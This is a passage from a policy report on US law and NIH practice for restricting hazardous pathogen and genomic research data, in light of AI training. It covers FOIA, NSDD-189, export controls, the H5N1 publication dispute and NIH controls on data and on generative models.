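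The OPEN Government Data Act would apply to the table only if a federal agency added it to its own holdings. The Act, part of the *Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2019), requires criteria for deciding which datasets agencies should not release. The criteria must take account of security, including the risk that a dataset harmless by itself becomes dangerous when combined with other available information. Of the three rules, this one comes closest to covering the worry about AI, since training a model combines many datasets.

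But the criteria must also reflect an expectation that agencies will disclose anything the public could obtain under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). The Congressional Research Service's *Data.gov* (2026) calls this reliance on FOIA a marked difference from earlier open-data policies. An agency that withholds data for security reasons therefore also needs a FOIA exemption.

Withholding a dataset does not necessarily hide its existence. Agencies must describe even the data they withhold in an inventory, and must publish any part of the description that FOIA does not protect. Congress excluded only data on national security systems from the inventory. A description is much less useful to an attacker than the data, but it could show them where to look.

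### Papers are harder to withhold

Nelson's list of limits applies only to data. She told agencies to make papers free "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law" and, in a general clause at the end of the memorandum, to take national security into account. An agency could perhaps use that clause to keep a paper out of a public repository, but Nelson gave no procedure for doing so. NIH's policy on papers has no counterpart to the "legal, ethical, or technical" factors in its data policy.

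Scientists have more choice before a journal accepts the paper. NIH does not require them to submit a paper, and they can decide what to include. The laboratory could describe its general findings and leave out the table. If a reviewer insisted on including the table in the supplement, it would become public with the accepted manuscript, regardless of the data plan. The scientists would have to settle this with the journal before acceptance.

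If the laboratory did not publish, it would have no duty to share a paper, but it would still need an approved exception by the end of the award to withhold its data.

### NSDD-189 and the gap between public and secret

A Cold War presidential directive limits what the government can do with unclassified research. In the early 1980s, officials worried that the Soviet Union was acquiring American technology through universities. In 1982, a National Academy of Sciences panel led by Dale Corson found that universities and open scientific communication played only a minor part in the losses. President Reagan signed the directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189, in September 1985.

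The directive covers federally funded "fundamental research" at colleges, universities and laboratories, meaning basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. The results should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible." If national security requires controlling them, the agency should classify the work, and should decide this before making the award. Agencies may not otherwise restrict how scientists conduct or report unclassified fundamental research, "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes."

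People disagreed from the start about how much that last phrase allowed. *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, a 1985 editorial in *Physics Today*, welcomed the directive as a clear exemption. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, called the phrase a loophole, noting that the memorandum sent to Cabinet officers with the directive emphasized agencies' power to control unclassified information under existing statutes.

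Classification would work poorly for the virus laboratory. Its members would need security clearances, which are generally limited to US citizens, and the university might not allow secret work on campus. Vaccine companies and foreign health agencies would lose access along with potential attackers. The current executive order on classification also forbids classifying basic scientific research that is not clearly related to national security. The government has an intermediate category, controlled unclassified information, but agencies can use it only if a law, regulation or government-wide policy calls for protecting the information. No such rule covers pathogen data in general.

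This leaves an agency few ways to restrict data short of making it secret. The laboratory's plan is different because the scientists are proposing the limits. NIH can probably accept controlled access that a laboratory proposes, since the directive's purpose was to stop agencies from interfering with scientists, not to force scientists to publish everything. A strict reader could still argue that the plan becomes a government restriction once NIH makes it a term of the award. It is less clear that NIH could demand controlled access from a laboratory that objected.

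NSDD-189 is still in force, and the Defense Department has endorsed it, according to AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*. But it is not a law, and a president can amend it or make separate rules for one field, as the July 2026 policy does for high-risk life-sciences research. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) writes that the directive's premise that open university research is a strategic advantage has come under pressure, mainly because of concern about China.

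### Freedom-of-information requests

FOIA lets anyone request records from a federal agency. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), the Supreme Court held that a grantee's data are not agency records unless the agency has obtained them. Congress narrowed this protection in 1998, and the resulting regulation requires an agency to obtain a grantee's data on request if the data relate to published findings that the government used in developing an action with the force of law, such as a pollution limit. Measurements of virus variants would rarely meet that test, so the table is unlikely to be released under FOIA while it stays at the university.

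Hazardous data would be less safe from disclosure in a repository that NIH ran, where it would probably count as an agency record subject to FOIA. FOIA exempts classified information and information that another statute protects, but it has no general exemption for unclassified information that is dangerous. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Navy had refused to release data and maps about explosives stored at a base in Washington State. The Supreme Court ruled that the exemption the Navy relied on covered only personnel matters. Another exemption might protect some security information in law-enforcement files, but a table of virus measurements is unlikely to qualify.

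Congress has closed this gap for other kinds of biological information. One statute lets health officials withhold research data that could identify a person, and another protects registration records that show which laboratories hold select agents. Neither covers data on how a virus behaves. If NIH built a pathogen repository modeled on the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes, someone who was denied access could file a FOIA request for the same data and might succeed.

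Having a university or nonprofit run the repository instead would avoid most of the problem under current law, as long as NIH did not obtain or control the data. It would conflict with the Belfer Center's plan for a federal office that stores biological datasets, unless Congress also passed a new exemption.

### Export controls

US export rules cover technical information as well as goods. Sending controlled information abroad can require a license, and so can sharing it with a foreign scientist in the United States. Commerce Department regulations exempt information that is already public and the results of fundamental research that scientists intend to publish. COGR, an association of research universities, wrote in 2001 that NSDD-189 kept university research outside export controls. But it also described how Congress had moved research satellites and their data to a different control regime,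 which is an example of the statutory exception in use.

The exemption complicates controlled access. The regulations define fundamental research as work on which the scientists have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. If the virus laboratory agreed to limit access to its table on security grounds, the table might no longer qualify for the exemption. The laboratory could then need a license to show some of the information to a foreign colleague, even though it could have posted the same information online for anyone to download.

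How often this would happen is uncertain. The export rules control technology for developing or producing listed pathogens, and many measurements might not count as that. But a university lawyer who was unsure would have a reason to recommend open release, even though the rules are meant to restrict it. Export law was also one of the legal problems with redacting the H5N1 influenza papers. The Commerce Department could reduce the problem by stating that controlling access for biosecurity reasons does not by itself remove the exemption.

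### Conditions on grants and the First Amendment

The First Amendment protects scientific publication, and probably datasets too. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about doctors' prescribing records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders that stop speech before it happens.

The government has more freedom when it funds the research. It can decide what a grant program is for and set terms to match, but the Supreme Court has held that it cannot use the money to control what recipients say outside the program. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend making compliance with biosafety and biosecurity rules a condition of federal research funding. Most conditions of this kind, such as rules on locks or training, raise no serious speech problem, but a condition that limits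 what scientists can publish is legally riskier.

NIH once offered Stanford University a contract for artificial heart research, on condition that the researchers get official approval before releasing preliminary findings. Stanford refused the condition, and NIH gave the contract to another university. In 1991 a federal district court ruled for Stanford, finding the condition unconstitutional and its wording too vague. The decision does not bind other courts, but it suggests that a rule against publishing "hazardous" results would be hard to defend if it did not define the term.

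Controlled access to one table is a much smaller burden on speech. The virus laboratory could still publish its conclusions and debate them in public, and other scientists could apply to check the data. A clear rule with a right of appeal would also be easier to defend than a vague one. Bloomfield and colleagues propose both, and cite free expression as a reason for caution. But their rules would also bind privately funded scientists, who have not accepted grant conditions, so the government would have to defend the rules as direct regulation of speech.

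### *United States v. Progressive*

The main test of whether the government can stop the publication of dangerous scientific information came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish journalist Howard Morland's article on how hydrogen bombs work. Morland had no security clearance and said he had relied on public sources and interviews. After officials saw a draft, the government asked a federal court to block the article.

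The government relied on the Atomic Energy Act, which creates a category called restricted data. The category includes all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, unless the government has removed the data from it. Such data is often called "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without an official having to classify it. The government read the rule as applying even to something a private citizen had worked out from public documents. The Act also allows the government to seek a court order against disclosure.

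Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the article in March 1979. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly blocking the article would seriously infringe the right to publish, but wrongly allowing it could contribute to a nuclear war. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. Warren considered that case different because the documents were historical and no statute had clearly authorized an injunction.

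The injunction lasted about six months. In September a Madison newspaper published a letter in which another amateur researcher gave similar information, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article in its November issue. No appeals court decided whether Warren was right, so the case is weak authority for either side.

A similar lawsuit over pathogen data would be harder for the government to win. Congress has never created a biological equivalent of restricted data, so the government would have no statute like the one that helped persuade Warren. It would also have to show that publishing a particular table was likely to cause grave and fairly direct harm, which is difficult because researchers have not yet measured how much one dataset adds to a model's abilities.

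Withholding might work better for a table of measurements than it did for Morland's article, though. Morland described ideas that a determined outsider could piece together, and at least one other person did. Thousands of measurements are much harder to reconstruct without doing the experiments. This advantage lasts only until someone posts a copy, and it will shrink if AI models learn to predict the measurements from public sequences.

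Congress could pass a "born secret" law for biology, but it would fit AI badly. If the definition covered information that people derive from public sources, as the government claimed in 1979, it might also cover a model's predictions. A scientist could then create restricted data by asking a model about a virus. Biology also has far more legitimate users than bomb design. A law that authorized controlled access to a short list of newly measured data would be less drastic and easier to defend in court.

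### Could a funder act now?

The best argument that NIH needs no new authority starts with the data management and sharing plan. The virus laboratory could propose controlled access on ethical grounds, name a suitable repository and explain who would qualify. If NIH approved the plan, posting the table openly would violate the terms of the award. The laboratory could also add limits if an ordinary project produced an unexpectedly dangerous result, because researchers can revise their plans with NIH's approval. NIH would have less leverage after the funding ended, when it could respond to a violation mainly by considering it in future award decisions.

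NIH could also write general rules before Congress acts. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an NIH-only system undesirable, but they note that the agency helped pioneer protections for human research subjects and safety guidelines for genetic engineering. In a March comment, the think tank FDD (2026) said NIH was already updating its controlled-access policy and revising its Genomic Data Sharing Policy. FDD was concerned about China's access to American genomic data, but the genomic policy applies to large-scale data from any species, so NIH could use the revision to add terms for viruses.

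The opposing argument is that scientists will rarely use an exception nobody has told them about. They need a compelling justification to plan for controlled access, but no special justification to plan for open release. NIH recommends plans of no more than two pages, and it removed a proposed question about data security because it thought institutions and repositories should handle the subject. But a repository cannot be expected to recognize a hazard that the scientists never mentioned. The AMIA slides also list the lack of a suitable repository among the reasons that do not generally justify withholding data. Scientists who could not find a controlled-access repository for virus data might therefore feel obliged to use an open one.

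Most laboratories will probably act as the second argument predicts, even though the first is the more accurate reading of the rules. NIH could bring practice closer to the rules by adding biosecurity to its examples of justifiable limits on sharing and naming a repository that accepts hazardous data. That would help scientists who already want to be careful. To make controlled access compulsory for the rest, NIH would need a much clearer rule, and preferably a statute that also dealt with FOIA.

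## The H5N1 publication dispute of 2011 and 2012

In late 2011 the US government tried to make the conclusions of two real H5N1 papers public while giving the details only to approved users, roughly as the virus laboratory in the previous section wanted to do with its table. Officials gave up after four months, and the journals published revised versions of both papers with the details included.

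The papers were about H5N1, a bird flu virus that rarely infects people but has killed more than half of those known to have caught it. By February 2013 the World Health Organization had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths, according to *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*, a report for Congress (Gottron and Shea, 2013). Nearly all the patients had been in close contact with infected poultry. Scientists did not know whether the virus could spread easily between mammals. The answer also mattered for public spending, because a government that knew such spread was impossible could spend its money preparing for other threats.

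Two NIH-funded teams, working separately, found that altered forms of the H5N1 virus could spread through the air between laboratory animals. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011 and submitted his paper to the American journal *Science*. Kawaoka submitted his to the British journal *Nature*.

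Nobody had decided beforehand what to do with such results. Gottron and Shea write that NIH did not know the results were dual-use until the teams submitted their papers. Dutch authorities had reviewed the safety of the Rotterdam experiments and issued a permit, but according to a government letter to the lower house of the Dutch parliament, the reviewers did not consider whether the results should be published.

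### December 2011: conclusions without details

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), an advisory panel of outside experts, to review both papers. The board voted unanimously that the journals should publish the general conclusions but leave out the methods and other details needed to repeat the experiments. It also wanted the authors to explain the purpose of the research and their safety precautions more fully. NIH's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), agreed and passed the advice to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation, according to NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011).

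Board members gave their reasons in a January 2012 article, which appears with other official statements in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They feared that a person, organization or government could use the details to cause a pandemic deadlier than that of 1918. They also thought much of the public benefit would come from the warning, since governments could start preparing without knowing exactly how the scientists had altered the virus. They called their recommendation unprecedented in the life sciences and acknowledged that the precedent could do harm. Michael Imperiale, one of the members who signed the article, co-wrote the proposal for Biosecurity Data Levels 14 years later.

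The board wanted some people to have the details, and the government promised to find a secure way to share them with those who needed them for public health. Nobody had yet built such a system. NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012), which the board wrote the following November, says that the journal editors would consider leaving the details out only if one existed.

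### The pause and the WHO meeting

On January 20, 2012, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause in some of their experiments so that governments could discuss the problem. They would stop trying to make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals and stop experimenting on the strains that already did. NIH and other US agencies said they would also observe the pause, which lasted about a year. The pause did not cover existing results, but the NSABB had also discussed a moratorium on communicating them, and the two journals were voluntarily holding the papers back.

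In February the WHO brought 22 people to Geneva, including scientists involved in the research and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. Under tight security, they read both the full papers and the versions with details removed. They agreed that publishing the full papers would be better for public health, but that a campaign to explain the research to the public and a review of the safety issues should come first. The details could help laboratories monitoring bird flu notice when a natural strain was becoming more dangerous. Some participants doubted that removing the details would achieve much, because the teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing.

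In a Dutch committee debate in March, one member of parliament objected that the WHO had invited too many virologists, including researchers from Rotterdam, and few or no security experts. The transcript is in the Tweede Kamer's *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* (2012), a parliamentary file on bird flu.

The complaint is a good reason to discount the group's views on terrorism, which was not its subject. The WHO had asked the group for practical solutions and told it not to debate the wider concerns about the research. The group's finding that nobody could quickly set up a system for sharing the details deserves more weight, because its members included people from countries that would have needed to use that system.

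### March 2012: the second vote

HHS reconvened the NSABB on March 29 and 30 to consider revised versions of both papers. The board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's. It voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some further scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on each side:

| Question | Majority | Minority |
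|---|---|---|
| Could someone soon misuse the details? | Probably not, because neither paper appeared to describe a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, in Fouchier's case, because the virus appeared to spread through the air and to be as harmful as the natural strain |
| Would the details help health officials? | Yes, they could improve monitoring and guide decisions about vaccine stockpiles | Not soon, because natural strains might change in other ways and monitoring was too weak to catch a dangerous one in time |
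| How would publication affect cooperation between countries? | Withholding the details could damage cooperation that everyone needed in a pandemic | Cooperation was essential, but publication would probably bring few benefits in the near term |

The minority also worried that laboratories would watch for the changes in Fouchier's paper and miss more important ones. The minority was less concerned about Kawaoka's paper because he had worked with less harmful strains.

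The board's members had read the same paper but disagreed about how dangerous the virus was. Before the vote, they learned that the animals infected through the air had not died. Six members still thought the virus was as harmful as its natural parent, and Dutch ministers told the Tweede Kamer much the same three weeks later. The board later wrote that decisions like this one ultimately depend on "informed but subjective judgments."

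This clarification was one of several changes since the first vote. The board had also seen unpublished data on how H5N1 was changing in nature, and national security officials had given it a classified briefing. Kawaoka thought members had come to better understand the work's public-health value, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies*. Gottron and Shea note that the board did not say how much weight it gave each factor. Because some of the evidence was secret, outsiders could not judge whether it justified the reversal.

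In December, members could recommend removing the details from the papers because they expected health laboratories to receive them privately. In March, they asked about the promised access system and learned that officials had not yet found one. A second vote to remove the details could have kept them from the people who monitor bird flu. The board did not list this risk among its reasons for recommending publication, but the risk probably influenced some votes. In the same document, the board urged the government to create an access system quickly because it expected other results soon that should not be public.

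Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, wrote to NIH that a flawed review had led to flawed decisions, and NIH replied by letter. On April 20, NIH director Francis Collins announced that he and the HHS secretary agreed with the majority. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper online on May 2, and *Science* published Fouchier's on June 22.

### Why the access plan failed

The first problem was deciding who would qualify to receive the missing details. A public-health laboratory in Southeast Asia, for example, would have needed them to examine new samples, and so would the laboratories that supplied the samples. If the laboratory found a worrying strain, it would have had to explain the concern to its own government, the WHO and probably neighboring countries. All of them would have had a legitimate need to know, and any of them could have passed the details on. The WHO group concluded that nobody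 could get the information to so many scattered users and keep it confidential.

The WHO group also asked which organization would control access and did not find an answer. Gottron and Shea add that someone would have had to store the information, check future applicants and set penalties for leaks. Scientists who built on the restricted results would have wanted to publish their own papers, which could have revealed what the original papers left out.

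The journals were poorly placed to do the job because they exist to distribute information and HHS had no authority over them. *Nature* commissioned its own assessment of the risks and benefits, which favored full publication. It then announced that it would not consider removing key details from any future paper or restricting them to selected readers. The editors of *Science* instead supported an international system for giving such details to people with a need to know.

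Several laws and agreements made the plan harder to carry out. If the scientists had accepted security restrictions, they could have lost their exemption from US export rules, and many of the people the plan was supposed to reach were abroad. Other countries had their own export laws, so US permission would not have been enough.

A more political obstacle was the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework, which WHO members had adopted in 2011 after years of difficult negotiations. Under it, countries share samples of dangerous influenza viruses and receive some of the benefits of the research in return. The H5N1 teams had used virus material from Vietnam and Indonesia. If countries that supplied samples could not see the results, they might stop sending them, and scientists would know less about the viruses most likely to cause a pandemic. The teams had received their samples before negotiations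 on the framework began, so its terms probably did not strictly apply. But a government deciding whether to send more samples would probably have cared more about how the United States had behaved than about when the earlier samples were sent.

Lack of time made most of the practical problems worse. The WHO group rejected the plan for these two papers "in view of the urgency" of the public-health needs, but it thought such a system might be useful later. No such system existed by November 2012, and the NSABB wrote that the only choices were open publication or severe restriction, such as classification. With several years to prepare, a government could write the rules, choose someone to run the system and approve the main laboratories. More time alone would not satisfy the countries that supply viruses, so their laboratories would need access from the start.

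### The Dutch export license

Fouchier's paper remained in dispute after the US decision to publish. The American debate had surprised the Dutch government, which saw an export license as the only instrument available, according to slides from a 2015 meeting in Geneva published by UNODA (2021), the UN's disarmament office.

European Union rules require a license to export certain pathogens or detailed information on how to develop or produce them. Dutch ministers decided that Fouchier's paper contained such information, so he needed a license before sending the new version to *Science*. The ministers applied the same rule to another paper he had written with Kawaoka and a British scientist.

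Fouchier argued that the work was fundamental research, which the EU rules exempt. In an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), the Dutch biosecurity expert Koos van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier had at other times said the work was meant to help prevent bird flu or find vaccines. He also doubted that much purely fundamental research remains in the life sciences. Many scientists could face the same problem, because they have to promise practical benefits to win a grant and may later need to call the same project fundamental.

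Henk Bleker, the state secretary responsible for foreign trade, told the Tweede Kamer that the government was enforcing a license requirement and had not banned publication. However, a Dutch newspaper had reported in March that Bleker thought the government could prevent publication by refusing a license, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study*, from the University of Minnesota news service CIDRAP. If the government can refuse a license, the requirement differs little from a ban for the scientist. Scudellari's *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov’t?* reported that Fouchier said he was prepared to publish without one. He could have faced up to six years in prison for doing so, and he eventually applied for a license under protest.

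On April 23 the Dutch government held a meeting of thirty experts in The Hague. Representatives of the United States, Britain, Japan, Vietnam and Indonesia attended, along with the WHO, the European Commission and both journals. The meeting was not meant to reach conclusions, but the Tweede Kamer later heard that it had helped the government weigh the risks and benefits. Four days later, Bleker (2012) announced in *Vogelpestcrisis (Aviaire influenza)* that he had decided to grant the license. He had taken into account the NSABB's advice and the US government's decision to accept it.

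Erasmus Medical Center went to court anyway, to challenge the idea that scientists need an export license to publish. A Dutch court ruled for the government in September 2013. The ruling meant that similar studies would also need a permit, according to CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings*. An appeals court annulled the decision in the summer of 2015, on the grounds that Erasmus already had its license and the lower court therefore had nothing to decide. As a result, the courts never settled whether the work was fundamental research or whether the government had the right to demand a license. Van der Bruggen thought most people would assume that the requirement still applied.

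The dispute shows that several governments can have a claim to the same research. The United States had funded Fouchier's work, and the journal that planned to publish it was based there. His laboratory was in the Netherlands, and Vietnam and Indonesia had supplied virus material for the two studies. Either the US or the Dutch government could make publication more difficult, but neither could guarantee it alone. Both agreed to publication, within a week of each other. If the Dutch government had refused the license, Fouchier could have published only by breaking Dutch law, regardless of NIH's position.

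Controlled access to data could lead to similar conflicts. If a European laboratory produced virus measurements with NIH money, NIH might approve a plan to store them in an American repository, but the laboratory's own government might require an export license for the transfer. The two governments might also disagree about which users to approve. These questions would be easier to settle when NIH makes the award than after the measurements exist.

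### Two papers and many datasets

The H5N1 dispute is the best-known attempt to withhold details of federally funded biology, but it is an imperfect guide to AI training data. The NSABB judged two finished papers that people would read. A funder deciding what to keep out of AI models would have to consider what a model could learn from many datasets together, preferably before anyone released them.

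Some of the difficulties of 2012 would be smaller for data. The details withheld from a paper might fill only a few pages, which an approved reader could remember or repeat to a colleague. Thousands of measurements are harder to leak by accident, especially from a trusted research environment. An outsider could also work out a familiar laboratory method, like the ideas in Morland's hydrogen bomb article, more easily than a table of measurements. However, health laboratories would still need to share what they learned from the data, so no system could keep all of it confidential.

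The board's tests would be a poor fit for training data. Its November report listed four features of H5N1 research that might justify restricting the results:

- The research produces a strain that could do substantial harm, for example because it spreads more easily.
- The harm could happen soon.
- Vaccines and other defenses are missing or inadequate.
- Someone could misuse the results with little or no further information and with skills and materials that are easy to obtain.

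The board allowed that a study might justify restrictions without having all four. But few datasets would have the last one, since a table of measurements is of little use to an attacker without other data, a model and the skill to use them. An official who applied this test to one dataset at a time might approve them all and still release a collection that could train a dangerous model. A better test would be to compare models trained with and without a dataset, which would require less personal judgment than the board had to use.

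No agency could review every dataset as thoroughly as the NSABB reviewed these papers. The board considered them twice over several months, and the WHO and the Dutch government held their own meetings. But the number of difficult cases may be manageable. In 2012, under a new federal policy, NIH examined 785 of its projects on particularly dangerous pathogens and toxins and classified only 10 as dual-use research of concern, according to Gottron and Shea. A rule written for AI would probably cover more cases, because data can be useful for training a model even if nobody could misuse them directly.

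The most transferable lesson is to start looking for risks early. By the time the NSABB met, Fouchier had spoken about the work in public, and editors and reviewers had read both papers. The board said that scientists and funders should look for dual-use problems when they plan a project and throughout it. For data, the obvious time to do this is when writing the data management and sharing plan. Fouchier's team was surprised by its own success, according to van der Bruggen, so a laboratory might also have to revise its plan before choosing a journal. If *Nature* still holds the position it took in 2012, scientists who want controlled access to their data might have to publish elsewhere.

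Imperiale and Casadevall (2015), two former members of the board, wrote in *A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* that attention had largely moved from deliberate misuse to laboratory accidents. Much of the later debate about dangerous influenza research has therefore been about whether to do the experiments at all. Those arguments are of little help in deciding whether to release a dataset, because a dataset cannot escape from a laboratory and infect anyone.

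The NSABB's November report also raised the possibility of delaying publication of a result until defenses against the virus were ready. A delay is much simpler to run than controlled access, because nobody has to decide who qualifies. It would suit a dataset that is dangerous only until a vaccine already in development is ready. For other data, it would only postpone the problem, since AI developers could collect the files once the delay ended.

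## Other cases in which research data was held back

Scientists and officials have restricted other research data for much longer than the four months the H5N1 plan lasted. Four cases help show who decides on such limits, by what standard and for how long, and whether they work. The cases concern human genetic data, a botulinum toxin, the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, and GISAID, a virus database with user registration. Only the botulinum and 1918 decisions were about weapons or pandemics. NIH restricts genetic data to protect the people who gave it, and GISAID's terms protect the scientists who contribute. Those two cases are therefore more useful for learning how to run an access system than how to judge a hazard.

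### Pooled genetic data, 2008 to 2018

Early genome researchers released their data openly and protected participants by removing names and other labels. But DNA itself can identify a person. *Open Access Data Sharing in Genomic Research* cites a 2004 finding that 30 to 80 variable positions in the genome are enough to single someone out. NIH set up the Database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP) in 2006 and put individual records under controlled access. Pooled results, such as how common a variant was among all the patients in a study, stayed open.

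Two years later, *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures* (Homer, Szelinger and colleagues, 2008) showed that pooling did not fully hide people either. Its method could detect a person's DNA in a mixture even when that person had contributed less than 0.1 percent of it.

The method compares the person with both the pool and the general population. At each variable position, let *y* be the share of the person's two gene copies that carry a certain variant (0, 0.5 or 1), *p* the variant's frequency in the population, and *m* its frequency in the pool. The method calculates |*y* − *p*| − |*y* − *m*|, which is positive if the person is closer to the pool. Suppose the variant's frequency is 0.4 in the population, and a person with two copies joins 999 typical people. The frequency in the pool rises to 0.4006, so the result is 0.6 − 0.5994 = 0.0006. Chance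 differences at any one position are much larger, but they tend to cancel out over hundreds of thousands of positions, and the small positive signal remains.

This method requires already having a person's genetic data, and it reveals only that the person took part in a study. That could still be damaging if the study was about a stigmatized disease. As a result, NIH and the Wellcome Trust, a British research funder, restricted access to pooled data, according to *The Limits of Individual Identification from Sample Allele Frequencies*.

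NIH lifted the restriction for most studies in November 2018. Green (2018), in *Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, explained that scientists had kept publishing pooled results in papers throughout the decade, and that others had built popular public databases of them. NIH knew of no one who had used such results to identify a participant, except in research designed to show it was possible. It kept extra protection available for sensitive studies, such as those of isolated populations or stigmatizing traits.

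The restriction was a reasonable response to a new finding, but it blocked only one of several routes to the same kind of information. Much pooled data was public anyway, so the absence of known harm is good evidence that the risk was low. If NIH had restricted all of it, nobody could have told whether the restriction was preventing harm or was unnecessary. NIH took ten years to reverse a restriction it had imposed while it assessed the science. It consulted the public in 2017 and could probably have done so several years earlier.

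### What it costs to apply

Individual records remain under controlled access. Learned, Durbin and colleagues (2019), in *Barriers to accessing public cancer genomic data*, describe how this affects a childhood cancer project at the University of California, Santa Cruz. The project compares a sick child's tumor with thousands of others, so it needs data from many sources. Of its 11,485 samples, 11,239 came from public repositories.

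A simple application for access took two to three months, and a complicated one took up to six. Once the team had found a dataset, getting access to it and preparing it took five to six months on average. Once, the team waited a few months for permission, then learned that a paper's author had directed it to the wrong dataset. The right one was mislabeled, and the team had to apply again. Over about two years, the team spent some 350 hours on samples that turned out to be too poor in quality to use.

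*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* cites this paper in its criticism of NIH's access committees, but the paper is stronger evidence of delay than of arbitrary refusal. Learned and colleagues describe one refusal, and the stated reason was that the data would soon be available on a cloud platform. Fourteen months later, the data still were not there. NIH was responsible for only part of the delay. More than half of the project's 23 datasets came from a European archive, the university's own lawyers had to review the agreements, and a request to a Canadian partner needed approval from the country's finance ministry.

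Some of these problems are avoidable. Learned and colleagues wanted standard agreements and better descriptions of the data, so that scientists could tell whether a dataset was useful before they applied. They found that dbGaP already offered more detail than the European archive. NCBI's *dbGaP Modernization Update* (2026), from the NIH center that runs the database, announced new public pages in September that describe each study's design and files. A pathogen repository could do the same, although a description detailed enough to help an honest applicant might also help an attacker choose which dataset to try for.

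### Whether the controls held

The committees approve most requests. In a 2025 report on human genomic data, GAO wrote that NIH received about 47,200 requests in fiscal year 2023 and approved around 78 percent. NIH told GAO of 40 confirmed violations between July 2018 and May 2024. Ten were failures to cite a database, which GAO did not consider a security problem. The rest included seven cases of research outside the approved purpose, seven security breaches such as compromised servers, and three cases of access by unapproved users.

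NIH found thirty serious violations in six years, a small number compared with tens of thousands of requests a year, but it may have missed others. It learned of violations from researchers' own reports, whistleblowers and its review of renewal and closing paperwork. It did not routinely check whether users had encrypted the data or locked up their servers. GAO recommended proactive monitoring, and NIH agreed.

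A determined user can get past access controls, as one case shows. In 2018 a management professor at Cleveland State University applied for data on about 9,500 children, saying he was studying sex differences in brain size. McIntire (2026) reported in *Genetic Data From Over 20,000 U.S. Children Misused for ‘Race Science’* that the professor was working with a group who wanted to compare the intelligence of races, and that one of them had called the stated topic "a sneaky way" to get the data. The professor denies misleading NIH. In 2019 NIH ordered him to stop using the data and opened an investigation. About a year later, while still investigating, it approved his request for data from a second study, of more than 11,000 children. NIH suspended his access in 2021. He said he had destroyed the data, but could not say for certain whether a collaborator had kept a copy.

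The scientists who run the second study dispute parts of this account. In the ABCD Study's *Good open science improves the lives of America's youth*, they write that the professor himself published no articles using their data, but they confirm that he gave NIH misleading information and shared the data with an unauthorized person, who later posted analyses online.

The professor's case is worrying for pathogen data because he held a real university post, so an identity check would not have stopped him. Approval of each use did not stop him either, because the committee had only his description of the project to judge by. Approved users of most NIH repositories can download the data, and suspending their access cannot recover what they have copied. All of Us, which keeps its data on its own platform, is better protected. GAO describes random audits there and automatic alerts when someone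 moves a large amount of data.

Controls on data also do not cover what people write about the data. McIntire found that the chatbots ChatGPT and Grok had cited some of the group's papers when users asked about race and intelligence.

### Terms that follow the data into a model

In March 2025 NIH extended its controls on restricted human genetic data to AI models trained on that data. NIH was concerned that a generative model might memorize some of its training data and reveal it to people without permission to see it. *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NIH, 2025) treats such a model, including its parameters, as a derivative of the data. Approved users had already agreed not to share derivatives with anyone else, so NIH could apply the rule without a new law or contract.

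Scientists may still train generative models on the data if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users. They may not keep it after the project closes, though they can apply to renew the project. They also may not paste restricted data into a public chatbot.

NIH's limits on models are the nearest existing precedent for those that Bloomfield and colleagues would need alongside their data controls. NIH has shown that a funder can impose such limits in writing. Enforcement is weaker, because a closing report would look the same whether a model had been deleted or secretly copied.

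The reasons for the two kinds of restriction also differ. In its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), NIH asked for techniques that prevent models from leaking their training data. If those techniques worked well, NIH could let scientists publish their models. They would do little to reduce the risk from pathogen data, because a model could use what it learned to make dangerous predictions without repeating any measurement. Limits on models trained on hazardous data might therefore have to last much longer.

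NIH called its restriction a temporary pause and took comments until July 2025, but it apparently has not yet issued the promised guidance. Meanwhile, scientists outside the approved group cannot examine the models. AMIA (2026) has urged NIH to support reproducible AI development inside controlled-access systems, which would let approved scientists check one another's work.

The wider revision of NIH's data policies will probably not add terms for viral data. The draft NIH (2025) published in December would limit the genomic policy to human data, and the new accompanying controlled-access policy would not apply to nonhuman data, so a virus laboratory that proposed its own limits would have no NIH standard to follow.

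### The botulinum toxin report of 2013

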